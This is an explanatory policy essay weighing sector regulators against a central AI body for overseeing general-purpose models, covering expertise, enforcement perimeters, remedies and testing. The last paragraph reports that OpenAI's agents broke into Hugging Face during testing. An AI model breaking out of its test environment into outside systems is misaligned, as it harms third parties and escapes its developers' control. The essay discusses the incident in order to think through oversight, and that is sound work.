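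Supporters of a central body could still object that every sector regulator would need its own experts on the same few models. The FDA and the CFPB cannot compete for such people after their recent staff losses. Three agencies might also spend months investigating three products before discovering that all three had the same fault.

Another advantage of sector regulators is that they already have powers to act. The FCA could restrict the bank's assistant this week, whereas the AI Office could not enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act came into force. But sector regulators can use their powers only within their regulatory perimeters. Ofcom could not investigate xAI over illegal images people made privately with Grok, and the FCA is still reviewing how its perimeter should apply to general-purpose assistants. Changing each regulator's perimeter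 separately could take longer than creating one set of duties for developers.

The strongest argument for a central body is that it can order a model's developer to fix a fault. If 500 companies use the model, one order can protect all their customers, including those of companies that no regulator was watching. Christoph adds that a single enforcer avoids the uneven results that 27 national authorities have produced under EU data protection law.

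The same reach makes mistakes more harmful. When the US government forced Anthropic's models offline in June, it cut off every customer at once. A hospital that had built a useful tool on one of the models lost access along with a company that had built a dangerous one. A sector regulator can stop one use without affecting the others. A central body would therefore need a remedy short of withdrawal, such as ordering a developer to keep the previous version available while it repairs the new one. The AI Office could probably require this under its power to reduce risks, at least where the risk is systemic.

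The weakest part of some supporters' case is their hope that one central test could replace many separate ones. The update in the example improved the model's average benchmark scores, so a central tester who relied on those scores would have approved it. A central body could save work in other ways, by collecting a developer's list of known failures once, or by requiring the developer to announce every significant change to all the companies that use the model. Banks and device makers would then at least know when to repeat their own tests.

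Sector regulators have no good way to handle risks that fall outside every sector. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was a technology company and the model was still being tested. Police and courts can deal with a break-in afterwards, and California has sued OpenAI over this one. But because the agents were not advising a customer, diagnosing a patient or posting on a social network, no bank, device or communications regulator had a reason to ask beforehand whether the test environment was secure. The AI Office did ask, about three months after the break-in, but the research exemption may prevent it from acting on the answer.
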